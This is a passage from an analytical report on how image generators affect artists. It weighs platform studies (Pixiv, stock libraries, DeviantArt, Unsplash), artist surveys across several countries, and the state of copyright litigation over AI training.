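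Artists who uploaded less to Pixiv did not necessarily draw less. Some may have posted elsewhere or kept pictures for paying subscribers, and Wei mentions artists who left the site in protest. Kim and colleagues also could not see artists' total earnings.

### What buyers, platforms and newcomers gained

Buyers of stock images now have more to choose from, and they licensed more pictures after the library began accepting generated ones. The increase in licensing is better evidence of a benefit than the claim that variety increased. Goldberg and Lam report a 28% to 35% increase in variety in their introduction, but this appears to be a misplaced decimal point, since their tables show new images only about 2.8% to 3.5% further from the previous average for each keyword. The abstract of the 2026 talk describes generated images as heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit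 their value.

Generated images may work better than human-made ones for some uses. Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) tested banner advertisements over more than 173,000 impressions. The best generated banner had a click-through rate up to 50% higher than a human-made stock image. A small shop that can't afford a photographer benefits greatly if it can make such a picture itself. Because the comparison was with a stock photograph, it does not show that a generated image would outperform the work of a photographer hired for the campaign.

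Platforms could gain more subscribers and advertising revenue. The evidence is indirect because neither team of economists saw the platforms' accounts. Downloads from a stock library can rise without bringing in extra money if existing subscribers use more of their monthly allowance. On Pixiv, more pictures did not lead to more views.

Newcomers gained too. Within six months, more than 23,000 people had joined Pixiv as illustrators and posted mostly generated pictures, and many of them might never have shown any art otherwise. On the stock library, some of the income photographers lost went to other sellers. In Waikar's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (2025), Goldberg says of the less competitive sellers whom the change drove out, "Is that a bad thing? I'm not sure." The lower-quality sellers' exit may be ordinary competition, if the newcomers had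 a right to use generators trained on other people's pictures.

### Would the results be the same today?

The Pixiv data end in March 2023 and the stock library data in 2024, and image generators have improved greatly since. Given the same prompt twice, NovelAI's generator could draw the same guitarist with a different shirt and guitar, which made it a poor tool for comics. By 2025, the generator behind the Ghibli portraits could keep a person recognisable from one picture to another. Comics no longer have the same protection, so a study comparing illustrators with comic artists today might find only a small difference because both groups had lost work.

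Pictures from better generators should also compete more strongly with photographs, since some early generated pictures sold despite visible flaws. More buyers can now make pictures themselves in a chatbot, which would reduce sales of both human-made and generated stock images. The increase in stock sales may therefore have been temporary.

Other changes could soften the effect. The 2022 launch took artists by surprise, and six months gave them little time to change their subjects or business models. More artists may use generators by now, and the adoption rate of under 0.5% excluded those who used them only for sketches. Artists who planned to leave because of AI have probably already left, so later releases may drive fewer away. The existing studies are good evidence of the kinds of harm that competition causes, but weak evidence of how large each is in late 2026.

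### Separate pages and upload limits

Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms set aside pages for human-made art and limit mass uploads. Separate pages would keep generated pictures from taking the attention of viewers looking for human work, and upload limits would reduce the number of pictures competing for that attention.

Pixiv had already tried a mild form of separation. Four weeks after NovelAI's launch, Pixiv's *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work* (2022) announced a label for generated work, a filter and separate rankings. Illustrators therefore suffered most of the measured losses while these features were in place, though the features may have prevented worse losses. They were weak because the site showed generated work unless users changed a setting, and Automaton's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection* reports that many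 users didn't know about the filter. A page that showed only human-made art by default would be a stronger test of separation.

Such a page depends on honest labels, but the better it works, the stronger the incentive to leave the label off. The stock library reduces that incentive by charging the same price for every image and suspending sellers who mislabel their work. Pixiv runs its own detection software, and its users report suspicious pictures. Both checks will become harder as generators stop making obvious mistakes such as six-fingered hands. Honest artists may also have to prove they drew their own work.

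Upload limits can apply to everyone, so they depend less on identifying who uses generators. Fewer than 1 in 100 established illustrators averaged more than about 12 posts a month before the launch, whereas accounts that relied on generators exceeded 20 in about a fifth of their active months. A cap of 20 posts a month would therefore restrict many heavy users of generators and very few others. It would not affect most newcomers, since the median generator user in Wei's data had uploaded five pictures in total and the median human artist four. People could also avoid the cap by opening several accounts.

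In May 2023, Pixiv (2023) banned users from posting so much that they monopolise space, and barred generated work from its paid-request and subscription services. Weekly uploads then fell by about 10%. The number of new human artists had been about 4% lower in early 2023 than a year earlier, but it recovered after the new rules. Wei takes the recovery as a sign that strict rules make a site more attractive to human artists, but there was no comparison group, so it might have had other causes. Taking away the income may have mattered more than limiting the volume. Before the new rules, 16.4% of generated pictures linked to Pixiv's subscription service, compared with 5% of human-made ones.

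Cara, a portfolio site for artists, does not allow generated pictures in portfolios. This protects human artists from competition on the site, but they can still lose buyers who go elsewhere. It also excludes people who can only make pictures with a generator. A stock library has less reason to ban generated images, since they increased its sales.

Platforms could also pay the artists whose work they use. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) analyses payments to creators as a way for a platform to regulate generated content. Whether payment protects artists depends on who sells the generated images. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that sells its own generated content and earns more on it than on creators' work. The platform profits from selling as much of that content as it can without driving away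 the creators it needs, so paying them to stay can lead it to replace more of their work with generated content.

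## Lost commissions and falling pay

Image platforms record what artists upload and sell there, but not the commissions that clients have stopped sending, so researchers mostly ask artists about those. The answers cover four outcomes that news reports often don't distinguish.

Suppose an illustrator, Jo Marsh, draws a weekly picture for a gardening magazine at £300 each. If the editor generates the pictures instead, Marsh loses the commission. If the editor keeps Marsh on but offers £200, pointing out how little a generated picture costs, the fee falls. The editor might also generate each picture and pay Marsh £150 to correct the flowers, which changes the work from drawing to correcting. If Marsh leaves illustration for a job at a garden centre, later surveys of illustrators will probably miss Marsh.

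### British illustrators

The Association of Illustrators, which represents British illustrators, released a survey in autumn 2026. According to the Beijing News, 46% of the 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, compared with 32% in 2025. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months, though not necessarily because of AI.

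Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put the past year's loss at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives an average loss of £9,262 for 2025. A few large losses can raise an average far above the median, so the two figures do not show that losses shrank.

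All these sums are guesses about lost work, because clients rarely explain why they have stopped calling. Some illustrators will blame AI for an ordinary budget cut, and others will never learn that they lost a job to AI.

The survey also found that 31% of respondents had come under pressure to lower their fees and 27% to deliver faster. Clients had included generated images in the brief or reference pictures for 62%, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, notes that comic artists had lost some jobs to AI and been given others that involved redrawing its pictures. An illustrator who loses two original covers and gains three redrawing jobs has more work than before but may well earn less.

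The Association of Illustrators recruited respondents through an open link that it asked people to share. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, mentioned reduced fees and unauthorised use of artists' work before the questions began, and explained that the results would support campaigning. The association also asked to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected. But illustrators who had just lost a client had more reason to respond than those with plenty of work, so the 46% probably overstates the share among all British illustrators.

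Self-selection matters less for the rise from 32%, provided it worked the same way in both years. But the respondents may have been quite different people, since the association's report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000. The total depends heavily on who answers, as 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work, compared with 36% of the others. These figures imply that about two fifths of the sample belonged to the first group, and a smaller share in 2025 would have produced a lower total.

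Some of the increase also comes from the question counting past losses. Anyone who lost a job to AI in 2024 will still answer yes in 2026, so the share can grow even in a year when fewer clients switch to AI. But the rise is still steep. If the same people had answered both times, about one in five of those who had not lost work by 2025 would have lost some within a year.

The association itself warned against blaming AI for everything, because illustrators were also suffering from a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets.

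### Photographers who lost more and earned more

The Association of Photographers surveyed its members in January 2026, and about 600 of 3,000 replied. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) reports that the share who had lost commissions to generative AI was the same as a year earlier, but the average loss had risen 142%, from £14,400 to £34,900. The association's press release, *Brave New World?* (2026), misstates this as income being "down by 142%", although income cannot fall by more than 100%. Respondents reported that their income had risen by 10%, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.

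It is hard to see how both could be true of an ordinary member. Suppose a photographer earned £60,000 one year and £66,000 the next, and reports losing £34,900 to AI. Without AI, this photographer would have earned £100,900, 68% more than the year before. A few advertising photographers may have been able to expect a rise that large, but surely the average member could not.

The two answers may measure different things. A photographer who loses a £5,000 product shoot and fills the gap with a £4,000 wedding can truthfully report a £5,000 loss, although their income has fallen by only £1,000. A few very large losses could also have raised the average. One member estimated that turnover had fallen by more than 60%, or £50,000 to £100,000.

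Average income can also rise because low earners leave the profession. If 100 photographers earn £30,000 on average and ten who earn £10,000 each give up, the average rises by 7% to about £32,200, although nobody earns more. The reported rise in income therefore doesn't prove that AI did photographers no harm, and £34,900 doesn't measure how much poorer they became.

The association could ask members what share of their income comes from events and what share from products. Couples still need a photographer at the wedding, but a shop can generate a picture of a handbag. If product photographers' incomes fell while wedding photographers' incomes rose, AI would be a much more convincing explanation than the economy.

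The totals in circulation need even more caution. Doran puts the loss for the whole membership in 2025 at £43.2 million, and PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* gives £104.7 million for 2026. Both figures equal the average loss multiplied by 3,000 members, but those members include students, assistants and agencies, and 42% of respondents had lost no work to AI. If the average covers only people who lost work, the roughly 348 respondents who did lost about £12 million in total. Any higher total relies on assumptions about members who did not reply.

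### Germany and Japan

The Illustratoren Organisation, Germany's professional association for illustrators, ran its survey in 2023 and again in the summer of 2025, when 856 people replied. *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025) reports that the share who felt the effects of image generators rose from 23% to 63%. These effects could include a client sending a generated sketch or an illustrator using a generator for ideas. However, 84% of respondents saw image generators as a threat, and only 26% saw them as a helpful tool.

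In the same survey, over half of respondents had raised their hourly rate or planned to, and more had already raised it than in 2023. But among those who illustrated for 35 hours a week or less, 58% wanted more of this work, and the most common obstacle was a shortage of commissions. Illustrators who raise their rates can therefore still earn less per year if they get fewer commissions. Of the full-time freelancers, 23% had a net turnover of less than €12,000 in 2024, so losing even one regular client would be serious for many of them.

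In Japan, the Freelance League collected 24,991 responses from manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income to generative AI in the past year and 2.7% had lost more than half, while 88.6% considered AI a threat to their livelihood. Like the British associations, the League was campaigning. It wanted labels and payments to artists whose work trains AI models. The large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for bias from who chose to answer.

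A smaller Japanese survey, conducted in spring 2026 by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association, questioned about 300 creators, including illustrators and designers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22% said that generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, 9% that it had raised it, and 49% that nothing had changed. The most common reason given for a loss was that companies had replaced orders with AI (40%), followed by competitors' use of AI (24%). Clients had also begun to demand proof from 24% of respondents that they had not used AI, and few clients are likely to pay for the time this takes.

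### Two surveys with opposite moods

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) vetted their respondents more carefully in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. They surveyed 378 people, mostly in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. The 343 recruited through online communities had to supply evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. The other 35 came from a convention for professional artists or through artists the researchers trusted.

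In this group, 54% said that generative AI had reduced their income and 43% were neutral. Larger shares said it had reduced their opportunities for income (90%) and their job security or the stability of their clientele (75%). A third had seen deadlines shorten, while 65% had noticed no change.

The checks kept out impostors but could not correct for who wanted to take part. The first author, who is also an illustrator, invited artists in their network to spread the word, and the invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong negative views may be overrepresented.

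A survey by Adobe, which sells creative software and an image generator, found almost the reverse. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that 85.6% of working creatives in one survey were positive about AI on balance, although 46.2% of the American professionals also called it a threat to their profession. The questionnaire did not name Adobe, which should have limited flattery. Its respondents included designers and video editors, who use AI for tasks such as removing a distracting background, whereas 85% of the artists in the study by Jiang and colleagues never used generative AI in their work. Neither sample represents artists as a whole.

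### Pay, hours and freelance jobs

Artists who answer surveys have to guess what would have happened without AI, while economists try to estimate it by comparing groups of workers. In an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, the economist Christos Makridis summarises a 2026 difference-in-differences study of artistic occupations in the United States. He compared occupations where language models can help with a large share of the tasks to those where they can help with few, before and after late 2022.

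Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others. Some estimates suggested weaker employment growth in the exposed occupations, but others did not. Working hours responded more clearly than pay. Makridis suggests that artists may now produce more versions and coordinate more without getting a raise. If so, their hourly pay has fallen even though their annual earnings look stable. For example, working 42 hours a week instead of 40 for the same earnings cuts hourly pay by almost 5%.

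The study has a serious weakness as evidence about image generators because it measures exposure to language models. Language models can do little of an illustrator's drawing, so the study may count illustrators as less exposed even though image generators can do a good deal of that work. This would put some of the artists most at risk in the comparison group and hide their losses. The study is better evidence about artistic occupations that involve a lot of writing. Average earnings also leave out people who have quit.

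Online freelance marketplaces allow a more direct test. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared job posts on a large marketplace before and after image generators came out in 2022. Posts for image work fell by 17% relative to posts for jobs that depend more on manual skill. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in affected occupations got fewer jobs and earned less, and that a strong record of past work did not protect them. These results do not carry over to a studio's permanent staff, because clients use such sites mostly for small, one-off tasks that are easy to hand to a generator. Both studies cover only the early generators.

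*Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a cruder statistic that gets more attention: the United States has lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since 2022. The count covers far more than image-making, and a fall that began around the time ChatGPT appeared could have many causes. Without a comparison with similar workers, the figure is no better than the surveys at separating the effects of AI from those of a poor market.

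### Adobe's case for redistribution

Adobe summed up its June 2026 research as "redistribution rather than replacement", meaning that AI takes over first drafts and finishing touches while people spend more time choosing between versions, dealing with clients and taking responsibility for the result. Adobe has an interest in this conclusion because it profits if creative workers stay in business and pay for AI tools. The evidence should not be dismissed for that reason, since Adobe describes it in enough detail to check.

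The main evidence is a rise in US job postings for creative professionals from about 10,500 in September 2025 to about 11,300 in April 2026, or 8%. But Adobe took the first count from the websites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble and the second from a data company, Revelio Labs, after Indeed changed its policy. Changing sources could easily produce an 8% difference even if the market had not changed. Employers may also post more jobs in April than in September.

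Even taken at face value, the growth was mostly in postings that asked for AI skills. Their share rose from 10% to 15%, or from roughly 1,050 postings to 1,700. Postings without that requirement rose from about 9,450 to 9,600, or less than 2%, so an illustrator who refuses to use AI would have found hardly any more openings than before. Postings also give little information about freelancers, who mostly find work without answering an advertisement.

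In Adobe's own interviews, several respondents said they made fewer pictures for social media because clients now generated their own. Adobe also reports a growing tolerance for work that is acceptable rather than excellent. Deadlines for pitches had shrunk from weeks to days. Clients at the expensive end of the market were stricter. One art director, for example, could use AI to sketch ideas but not to generate people in final advertisements. The evidence suggests that redistribution and replacement are both happening, in different kinds of job.

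### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from what they count.

| Who answered | Number | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German illustrators, 2025 | 856 | Feels effects of image generators | 63% |
| British photographers, 2026 | about 600 | Has lost commissioned work to AI | 58% |
| Verified artists, 2025–26 | 378 | AI has reduced income | 54% |
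| British illustrators, 2026 | 549 | Has lost work because a client used AI | 46% |
| Japanese creators, 2026 | about 300 | AI reduced income in the past year | 22% |
| Japanese freelancers | 24,991 | AI cut income by at least 10% in the past year | 12% |

Artists in the British surveys could answer yes if they had a single job cancelled, whereas those in the larger Japanese survey needed to have lost at least a tenth of a year's income. Because the surveys did not ask similar artists the same question, the table cannot show that British artists have fared four times worse than Japanese ones.

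Early image generators competed more with illustrators than with comic artists, as Kim and colleagues showed on Pixiv, which helps explain why the effects differ between trades. Clients' attitudes also matter. One illustrator in the study by Jiang and colleagues found that publishers strongly discouraged AI while advertisers were more relaxed about it. Another reported that art directors would blacklist an illustrator they caught using it.

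A survey by Queen Mary University of London found that generative AI affected freelancers the most. Yet in the study by Jiang and colleagues, artists whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or people who dealt directly with clients, while those whose superiors encouraged it tended to have formal jobs. The likely reason is that clients who are happy with generated pictures stop hiring freelancers, who then hear only from clients who want human work. Employees stay at the company and are told to use AI. One artist recalled a boss saying that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai".

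Established artists with steady work may be safer. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), which covers a survey of 1,500 illustrators, reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain and falling for part-timers. But some of this gap may exist because full-time illustrators who lose enough work become part-timers. A good record also gave artists no protection on the online marketplace, perhaps because clients there are strangers with no loyalty to a particular artist.

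### Forecasts that circulate as findings

Articles about artists' pay often quote two projections for 2028 from UNESCO, the UN's culture agency. According to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds*, these are a 24% fall in music creators' revenues and a 21% fall in the income of people who work in the audiovisual sector. Neither figure measures what has happened to illustrators or photographers, and a drop in music revenues would be poor evidence about them, since musicians depend heavily on streaming and concerts.

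The British campaign report that uses the illustrators' and photographers' surveys contains a similar figure. According to The Independent, it puts one in three creative jobs at risk from generative AI, meaning that people still have these jobs but could lose them.

### Beginners

People usually enter illustration and design through simple jobs, such as icons, small website drawings and routine social media posts. Clients seem to be handing these to generators first. An illustrator in the Nikkei survey mentioned companies that now generate generic icons and simple designs, and Adobe's respondents had lost social media work. An established artist can easily absorb the loss of a £50 icon job, but a beginner also loses practice with a paying client and published work to show the next one.

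Beginners have less bargaining power. Even without AI, 51% of the German illustrators received requests for unpaid work, and younger ones received them more often. An editor who can generate a passable picture in a minute has even less reason to pay a newcomer properly.

Despite this, Adobe estimates that about 12 million American adults are training to become creative professionals, around three times the combined number of current professionals and students of creative subjects. If only one in ten succeeded, 1.2 million newcomers would join a field of about four million. But more than half of these would-be professionals had no formal creative education, so the estimate is better evidence of how many people want creative careers than of how many will compete for work. Of the would-be professionals, 77% regarded generative AI as very or extremely important to their future career.

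An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that it was demoralising to watch younger artists abandon their work because they saw no future in it. Adobe's *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026) found that younger creatives were the least excited about AI, while mid-career professionals were among the most enthusiastic. This fits the idea that AI is most useful to people who already have clients and can judge a draft. People training to enter the field may feel differently because 93% of them are switching from other occupations, such as engineering or accounting, and have not spent years learning to draw.

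Departures from the profession are the hardest outcome to count. In the Nikkei survey, 6% of respondents had decided to stop creative work or were considering it. The German survey had 1,278 respondents in 2023 and 856 in 2025. Some of the 2023 respondents may have left the profession, but others may have ignored the second questionnaire. None of these surveys tracked the same artists from year to year, and none could include school-leavers who decided against art college. Art schools' application numbers and associations' records of lapsed members would be good places to start looking for evidence of departures.

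## Training on artists' work without consent

Many artists who have lost work to image generators also object that companies trained the generators on artists' pictures without asking. Marta Lind, the invented painter of the foggy harbour, might argue that a company copied her paintings from her website without permission, that the paintings were valuable to the company because it needed pictures to train its generator, and that the generator now competes with her. She might conclude that the company has wronged her, or at least owes her money.

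An artist might object to all training on their work without consent, or only to training without payment. American musicians may record a cover of a published song without the songwriter's agreement if they pay a set fee, and few people would say that this wrongs the songwriter. An artist who wants to forbid training altogether is asking for more control than songwriters have over covers, and needs a stronger argument than an artist who wants a fee.

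### Did anyone agree?

Model makers rarely asked artists before training on their work. Lind put the harbour picture online so that galleries and buyers would find it, not to help build a competitor. Defenders of the model makers say that anyone who puts a picture on the open web expects strangers to look at it, save it and learn from it. Search engines also copy pictures without asking, but most artists are glad they do because search engines send visitors to their sites, whereas a generator gives people a reason not to visit.

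Photographers on Unsplash, a large free picture library, had agreed to a licence that lets anyone use their photographs for free, including commercially. In August 2020 Unsplash announced a dataset covering 25,000 of these pictures, which companies could use to train commercial AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, report that contributors were not paid and could opt out only by deleting their pictures or their accounts.

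Unsplash's contributors had consented on paper, and Unsplash kept to its terms, though it stretched them further than many contributors could have expected. A photographer who agreed in 2016 that a bakery could put a picture on its menu was probably not thinking about AI. But a licence that covered only the uses the photographer had in mind would be of little help to the bakery.

### Learning like a student

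Companies often reply that machines learn as people do, and that nobody calls it theft when art students study other artists' pictures without asking. In a 2025 ruling in authors' lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared training a language model to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

Like a student, a generator mostly retains general patterns, and it reproduces whole works mainly when they are very famous. But students' learning may be acceptable for reasons other than how it works. Artists tolerate students learning from their work partly because they learned that way themselves. Each student also needs years of practice and then becomes only one more competitor, whereas millions of people can use a finished generator at once.

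Rules about copying have changed before when copying became cheaper. England had no copyright law when scribes copied books by hand, and Parliament passed the first one in 1710, long after the printing press arrived. So even if machines and students learned the same way, the same rules might not suit both.

The comparison also doesn't address how the company got the pictures. A student who learns from a stolen textbook has still stolen it. Alsup decided that the training was lawful but that building a library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

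### One artist among billions of pictures

Another reply is that no single artist matters to a generator. Suppose a company trains on two billion pictures and 400 of them are Lind's. Her pictures make up 0.00002% of the total, and nobody would notice if the company left them out.

The same is true of almost every other artist in the collection, yet the generator couldn't exist without their combined work. A thief who steals a penny from each of a million bank accounts hardly hurts any customer but ends up with £10,000. Lind's small share therefore limits how much the company could owe her, but it doesn't show that the company owes her nothing. If the generator earned $1 billion a year and the company paid a tenth of that to the pictures' owners, with an equal amount for each picture, each picture would earn five cents and Lind would get $20 a year.

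Equal shares are crude because some pictures improve a generator more than others. Peukert and colleagues mention a proposal to divide royalties by Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with the average difference they make. Suppose two harbour pictures are nearly identical, and adding either or both would make the generator $10 more valuable. Removing just one would not lower the generator's value, so judged that way each picture seems worthless. The Shapley method instead averages over both orders in which the company could add them. Whichever picture comes first adds $10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets credit for $5. With billions of pictures, nobody could work through every order, so a real scheme would have to rely on estimates.

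Some artists contribute a significant share of an image generator's value. Users put Greg Rutkowski's name in tens of thousands of prompts, and an add-on trained on 20 pictures by one illustrator gets nearly all its value from that illustrator's work.

### Use without competition, competition without use

Evidence from the stock library and Pixiv shows that image generators compete with artists. But competing with artists is a separate matter from using their work, because a company can do either without the other.

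If a hospital uses a medical illustrator's drawings without permission to train a program that recognises rashes, the illustrator can object that the hospital should have asked, even though the program sells no drawings and takes away no commissions. A homeowner can likewise object to a stranger who sleeps in the spare room uninvited, even if the stranger leaves it tidy. Artists can also lose work to a generator that wasn't trained on their pictures. If a café owner makes croissant pictures with a generator trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright work, the illustrator who would have drawn the menu still loses the fee, even if none of that illustrator's work was used. This can happen even to an artist who has never put anything online.

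Lind's third premise therefore helps the argument only if using her pictures caused the competition. She would struggle to show that, because the generator would compete about as well without them. Artists as a group have a better case, since a generator trained only on old or licensed pictures might be worse, though how much worse is uncertain. Adobe says it trained its Firefly generator on licensed and public-domain material, and Firefly is a serious commercial product.

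### DeviantArt adds a generator

If artists object to the training itself, some of them will probably publish less where companies train on their work. Economists call this withdrawal, and DeviantArt, one of the largest art-sharing sites, provided a test of it.

On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt introduced an image generator, DreamUp, and by default included all the art on the site in its training data. Artists could opt out. The company reversed the default after two days, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 artists who make jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand. None used AI openly, and all had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured work before 2021.

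After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works a month than they would have had they followed the craft artists' trend. Lin's other calculations give drops of 10% to 19%, not all of them statistically reliable. The true drop could be larger, because some artists had deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data, or smaller, because craft artists posted slightly more after the launch, perhaps to stand out among the generated pictures, and that widened the gap.

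Lin also tracked 1,467 of these artists on Instagram. They posted 24% less on DeviantArt and 6% less on Instagram, but the Instagram drop was not statistically significant. Lin concludes that artists were withholding work from DeviantArt rather than making less of it. That is probably right for most of them, though the margin of error on the Instagram figure allows for a fall of about 18%.

There is less evidence that competition drove them away. Digital artists' views and downloads per picture did not fall measurably relative to those of craft artists. One of Lin's two methods shows a 22% fall in favourites, but Lin attributes this to a few very popular pictures. Artists with many downloads and artists with few cut back by similar amounts, and they did not hold back their best work in particular. By contrast, established artists who adopted AI posted 55% to 60% more.

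### 25,000 photographs from Unsplash

The Unsplash dataset came out two years before good image generators were widely available, so for that period it shows how people react to the use of their work when they face little competition from generated images.

Whether a photograph got into the dataset was partly luck. Unsplash used the first 25,000 pictures its database returned that editors had chosen and software had tagged as "nature". Peukert and colleagues compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures met the same conditions but were not included. Before the dataset's release, the contributors in it uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month. Afterwards, they uploaded 1.1 fewer a month than expected from the comparison group, a fall of 38%.

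These people seem to have been reacting to the dataset. Contributors with one picture in it cut their uploads by 22%, and those with several by 45%. Overall, uploads fell by 34% in the period before Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and by 49% after that. Those who advertised themselves for hire cut back more than others. Contributors in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid programme whose licence forbids AI training. But relatively few left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the accounts in the dataset had disappeared, compared with 3.8% of the others.

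Photographers with more nature pictures were more likely to be selected, however, and those in the dataset had been uploading about three times as much as the others. If both groups lost interest and uploaded 40% less for reasons unrelated to AI, contributors in the dataset would upload about 1.2 fewer pictures a month and the others 0.4 fewer. The method would wrongly count the 0.8 difference as an effect of the dataset. Peukert and colleagues got broadly similar results with a method that uses percentages, but a few very active photographers strongly affect those results. The 38% figure is therefore less reliable than it looks, although a general loss of interest would not easily explain why so many in the dataset joined a programme that bars training.

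As on DeviantArt, the change did not show up on Instagram, where the researchers could follow 1,084 of the contributors. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* points out that nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less. It also reports a more recent estimate that the release reduced the variety of new pictures on the site by around 4% over three years.

Economic theory does not always predict that contributors will withdraw. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute to something everyone can use, such as a free picture library, and are tempted to leave the work to others. When AI supplies similar contributions, people in the model have more reason to make the difficult ones, and overall quality rises. The model may describe volunteers who only want the library to be good, but many photographers on Unsplash also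 want clients, and those who worked for hire reacted most strongly.

### Why was the fall on Pixiv smaller?

The third estimate comes from Pixiv, where illustrators reduced their uploads by about a tenth after NovelAI launched its generator.

| | DeviantArt | Unsplash | Pixiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The site added its own generator | The site released a dataset for commercial AI | An outside company launched a generator |
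| Who reacted | 4,388 digital artists | 8,298 photographers | Almost 675,000 illustrators |
| Comparison group | 559 craft artists | 3,754 photographers with similar pictures | 60,000 comic artists |
| Monthly uploads | −21% | −38% | −10% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the different results to the choice of artists. The first two studies covered prominent people. Lin's artists had all appeared in the featured section, and Unsplash's editors had selected the photographers' work. Pixiv's data include occasional artists, who did not cut back as the busiest ones did, so a study that leaves them out will tend to find a larger fall.

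This can't be the whole explanation. Even the most productive 1% on Pixiv cut back less than the average artist in Lin's study. On Unsplash, the fall was still 40% after Peukert and colleagues left out the most active tenth of contributors. Lin also found no clear difference between more and less popular artists, although all the artists in that study were fairly successful to begin with.

DeviantArt and Unsplash offered their own users' work for AI training, so artists could protest by posting elsewhere. Pixiv's illustrators faced a generator made by an outside company, and leaving the site would have done little to stop it. Because they also lost bookmarks, the 10% figure for Pixiv probably reflects more competition and less protest than the other two figures. Any harm to comic artists also lowers the Pixiv estimate.

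Simple upload counts can't show whether AI changed how much artists post. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) found that established artists were posting less on DeviantArt while newcomers posted more. But it counted everyone who first posted after January 2022 as a newcomer, so that group started at zero and could only grow. Some established artists also leave a site every year, with or without AI.

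### Where the court cases stand

As of December 2026, no American court has decided whether training an image generator on artists' work without permission is legal. The rules differ between countries, and companies reveal little about where they get their data, according to Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*.

In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, but it still argued that the model was an illegal copy of its photographs. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model does not store the photographs, though Getty won a narrow trademark point about generated pictures that carried its watermark. Getty took the copyright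 question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal will not decide whether training in Britain is lawful, even if Getty wins.

In the United States, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added the AI company Runway. All four still face copyright claims, and Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing will be on 29 September 2027, nearly five years after the artists first sued. The judge will then consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of everyone in their position, and whether either side should win without a trial.

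Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney over its training and its pictures of their characters. They have an advantage over the Andersen plaintiffs because a recognisable picture of Darth Vader is much easier to show a judge than lost commissions. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney wants to narrow the suit, relying on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. The studios reply that a company can still be liable if it deliberately promotes infringement.

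The case could also reveal what a generator was trained on. In September 2026 a judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). In a newer suit, a car photography company accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

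### Fair use and the market

The American companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Harm from competition falls under the last factor, and lawyers disagree about which harm counts.

A generator that produced copies of Lind's harbour would clearly hurt the market for it. But most generated pictures don't copy a particular work. Lind could argue instead that she lost the fee the company should have paid to train on her work. Judges have been wary of this argument because it is circular. She has lost a fee only if the company needed her permission, which is what the court has to decide.

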